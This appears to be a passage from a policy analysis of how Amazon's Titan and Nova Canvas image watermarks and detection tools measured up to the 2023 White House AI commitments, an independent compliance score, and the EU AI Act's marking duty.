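The fifth commitment applies to "publicly available systems within scope". Elsewhere, the document limits the scope to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

"Titan" can't mean the image generator here, because Amazon had not yet announced it. Amazon was already using the name for a family of models, so the entry most likely refers to the text models in that family. Titan Image Generator is most naturally compared with DALL-E 2, and may well have been better. But the document does not define "overall more powerful", and it covers models that beat "any currently released models", so Titan Image Generator would also have had to beat any released image generator stronger than DALL-E 2. On a strict reading,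 Amazon could have argued that the promise did not apply to Titan Image Generator.

The White House changed which models the commitments covered in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the new wording covered models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. Nova Canvas would probably be covered if the comparison is with Titan Image Generator. It is unclear whether the change also applied to the commitments Amazon had signed in July.

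In its July 2023 announcement, Amazon said the White House commitments concerned future models more powerful than any then available. It could have argued that this excluded Titan, but it never did so publicly. Four months later, its executives treated Titan as covered. Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice president of data and AI, introduced the watermark as a way "to build on our commitments we made at the White House", SiliconANGLE reported. Vasi Philomin told The Verge that the watermarking was among those commitments, according to ETCentric. It is therefore fair to test Titan against the full text of the commitments.

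### The clauses one by one

| What the commitment asks for | What Amazon did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark | Marked Titan images from the first preview and Nova Canvas images from launch | Met |
| Provenance data, a watermark or both | Supplied a watermark from November 2023 and both marks from September 2024 | Met from the start, then exceeded |
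| A "robust" mechanism | Claimed resistance to various edits but published no error rates | Unproven |
| An identifier of the service or model | Named the model and platform in the Content Credentials | Met |
| No obligation to identify the user | Left the customer's name out | Consistent |
| "Tools or APIs" for checking whether the company's own system made something | Released a console tool and a preview API in April 2024 | Met on the wording, with narrow access |
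| Work with other companies and standards bodies | Joined the C2PA's steering committee in September 2024 | Met |

The timing condition leaves a large gap. This part of the promise covers only systems introduced after a company develops a watermark, so a company that never developed one could not break it. Amazon did not use this gap. It also marked every picture, including obvious cartoons, although the commitment exempts content that people can readily distinguish from reality.

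Before September 2024, the watermark had to identify the model on its own. Philomin told The Verge that Amazon wanted to mark a picture as made with AI and specifically with Titan. A positive result identified Titan indirectly, as long as Titan was the only model with the watermark. Once the detector also recognised Nova Canvas, the manifest was a better way to tell which model had made a picture. The commitment allows the identifier to be in either mark, so the manifest was enough to meet it.

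"Robust" is harder to judge because the White House did not define it. The document lists no edits that a mark should survive and sets no minimum detection rate. Without error rates, outsiders can't confirm that Amazon's watermark would have passed a reasonable test. The flaw that HiddenLayer found counts against the early version.

A separate commitment, on public reporting, required companies to disclose significant limitations in a model's performance. AWS (2024) announced AI Service Cards for both image generators in December 2024, and the missing error rates would have fit naturally there.

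### Who needed the tools

The commitment requires companies to develop tools for checking content but doesn't specify who should be able to use them. Generous and critical readings of the commitment differ mainly on this point.

On a generous reading, Amazon acted quickly and achieved a good result for a promise that carried no penalties. It had a watermark in its images four months after the promise, a working detector after nine months, and Content Credentials after 14. The text of the promise did not require both marks or a public detector.

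On the critical reading, the marks fell short of the commitments' purpose. In the introduction to the commitments, the White House describes a duty to make it "easy for users to tell" whether AI has generated or altered something. DW's *AI* reported that an official who briefed reporters spoke of making this easier for consumers. But Bedrock's users were mostly businesses that already knew where their pictures came from, and the people who needed help were those who saw the pictures later. Gizmodo raised this problem at the 2023 preview, and the detector's release solved it only for AWS customers.

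The marks arguably met the wording of Amazon's promise but fell short of its purpose, as critics say. Content Credentials gave the public a way to check images, but ordinary viewers had no convenient tool once the metadata was gone.

The text is also weak on how long the tools should last. Companies promised to "develop" them, but did not explicitly promise to keep them running after withdrawing a model. They intended the commitments as a whole to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. If AWS has now switched off its detector, it may not have broken the wording, even though people will still come across images its models generated.

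It is uncertain how much of this Amazon did because of the promise. SiliconANGLE noted that Titan was joining Google's Imagen and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3, in marking synthetic images. Amazon may have been following its competitors, although Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the same commitments, which could have influenced them too. Four months is also a short time to design, test and release a watermark, which suggests that Amazon had started work before July.

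### How Amazon described the link later

Amazon's executives mentioned the White House when they introduced Titan, but its later documents were less explicit. *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024), by Philomin, groups Amazon's work under headings that closely follow the commitments without naming the White House. The watermark and the preview API appear under a heading about enabling users to determine whether visual content is AI-generated, which is almost the wording Amazon had used for the fifth commitment a year earlier.

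The AI Service Cards echo another phrase from the White House document, "safe, secure, and transparent development". The Nova technical report cites the commitments both generally and in connection with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. It doesn't cite them in the passage on watermarks.

Amazon's clearest later statement was its reply to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. In December 2024 the center asked companies to report their progress on each numbered commitment, and it published the replies (Brennan Center, 2025). In its reply, dated 28 January 2025, Amazon listed content provenance among the areas in which it had invested "in line with those commitments". It cited the watermarks in Nova Canvas and Nova Reel and the C2PA metadata in Nova Canvas.

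Amazon wrote in the same reply that such technologies were meant to let consumers identify when and how AI had created or modified something. This supports the critical reading, because Amazon itself named consumers as the people its marks should help. But Amazon did not mention a detector in the reply or go through the commitments by number. Google did go through them by number in its reply, which made it easier to compare each promise with the evidence.

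Amazon made a similar promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies' list of good practices there included ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. The G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers also recommends watermarking or similar techniques where technically feasible, but Wang and colleagues note that companies did not sign it as they had signed some national commitments.

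In February 2024 Amazon joined an accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI content in elections. Twenty companies made eight pledges, some about flagging deepfakes and removing deceptive content. The Brennan Center called the pledges entirely unenforceable and criticised the lack of any way to measure progress. Amazon's marks could help a platform flag a fake election picture, but only if it read the manifest or had access to the detector.

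### An independent score

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They scored 16 companies using only what each had published about itself by 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest.

Amazon scored 20 of 30 points (66.7%), level with Meta and above the average of 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. Amazon received all four points available for watermarking and provenance.

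Fourteen of the 16 companies achieved that perfect result, many of them because they did not make audio or image generators and received the points by default. Amazon did mark its generated images, but it also received its audio point by default, because the Nova models of the time did not generate sound.

The point for detection tools is the most doubtful of the four. Amazon earned it with the existing Titan API, a reference to a detection method for Nova, and a statement that an updated API was coming. Because the indicator was scored yes or no, Amazon could not lose half a point for a tool that was still in preview or that few people could use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such indicators can be reductive, and they deliberately gave credit for steps that met a minimum standard. Their result is good evidence that Amazon had published something relevant to every clause, but they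 did not test whether the watermark survived editing or whether the detector was accurate.

They also found a weakness in the commitments themselves, since nobody set up a way to monitor them. They recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a promise, on what they did to meet each part of it and which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken. Such a report in January 2024 might have shown whether Amazon added the Titan watermark because of the promise.

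### What European law added

The commitments survived the change of US administration in January 2025, at least formally. Wang and colleagues note that the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the companies' promises. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, had described the commitments as a foundation for work with policymakers and governments, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The European Union went further by making marking a legal requirement.

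Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that the output can be detected as artificially generated or manipulated. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply where the AI only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the customer supplied. Slightly brightening a photograph would probably be exempt, but replacing a person's face would not.

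The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a large company as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *AI Act : à partir de demain, ChatGPT, Gemini et Claude vont devoir* (Jonniaux, 2026) gives the same December date for well-known chatbots already in use.

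The duty in Article 50 seems never to have applied to Amazon's image generators. Titan version 2 was due to end before the article took effect, and AWS withdrew Nova Canvas during the grace period. The duty could have applied to Nova Canvas only if AWS kept it running in Europe after 2 December, for example under a private arrangement with a customer. The marks in most Titan and Nova Canvas pictures are therefore voluntary.

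Even without the withdrawals, Amazon might not have been responsible for every picture. The European Commission (2026) explains that the legal duty falls on providers of AI systems, not on those who only supply a model. If a French company had built a poster-making app on Nova Canvas and sold it under its own name, that company could have been the provider, with Amazon's marks helping it to comply. The open C2PA format would have suited the interoperability requirement better than a watermark that only Amazon's detector could read.

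Independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content to help companies comply. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance. Other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will assess those methods individually.

Amazon does not appear to have signed. Neither Amazon nor AWS is among the 266 organisations on the Commission's list, updated on 18 November 2026. Of the other six companies from the July 2023 White House meeting, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while Inflection is not listed.

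Amazon can still comply with the law without signing the code. It did sign a separate EU code for general-purpose AI models in 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The withdrawal of Nova Canvas probably doesn't explain the missing signature, because Article 50 also covers AI-generated text, which other Amazon models still produce.
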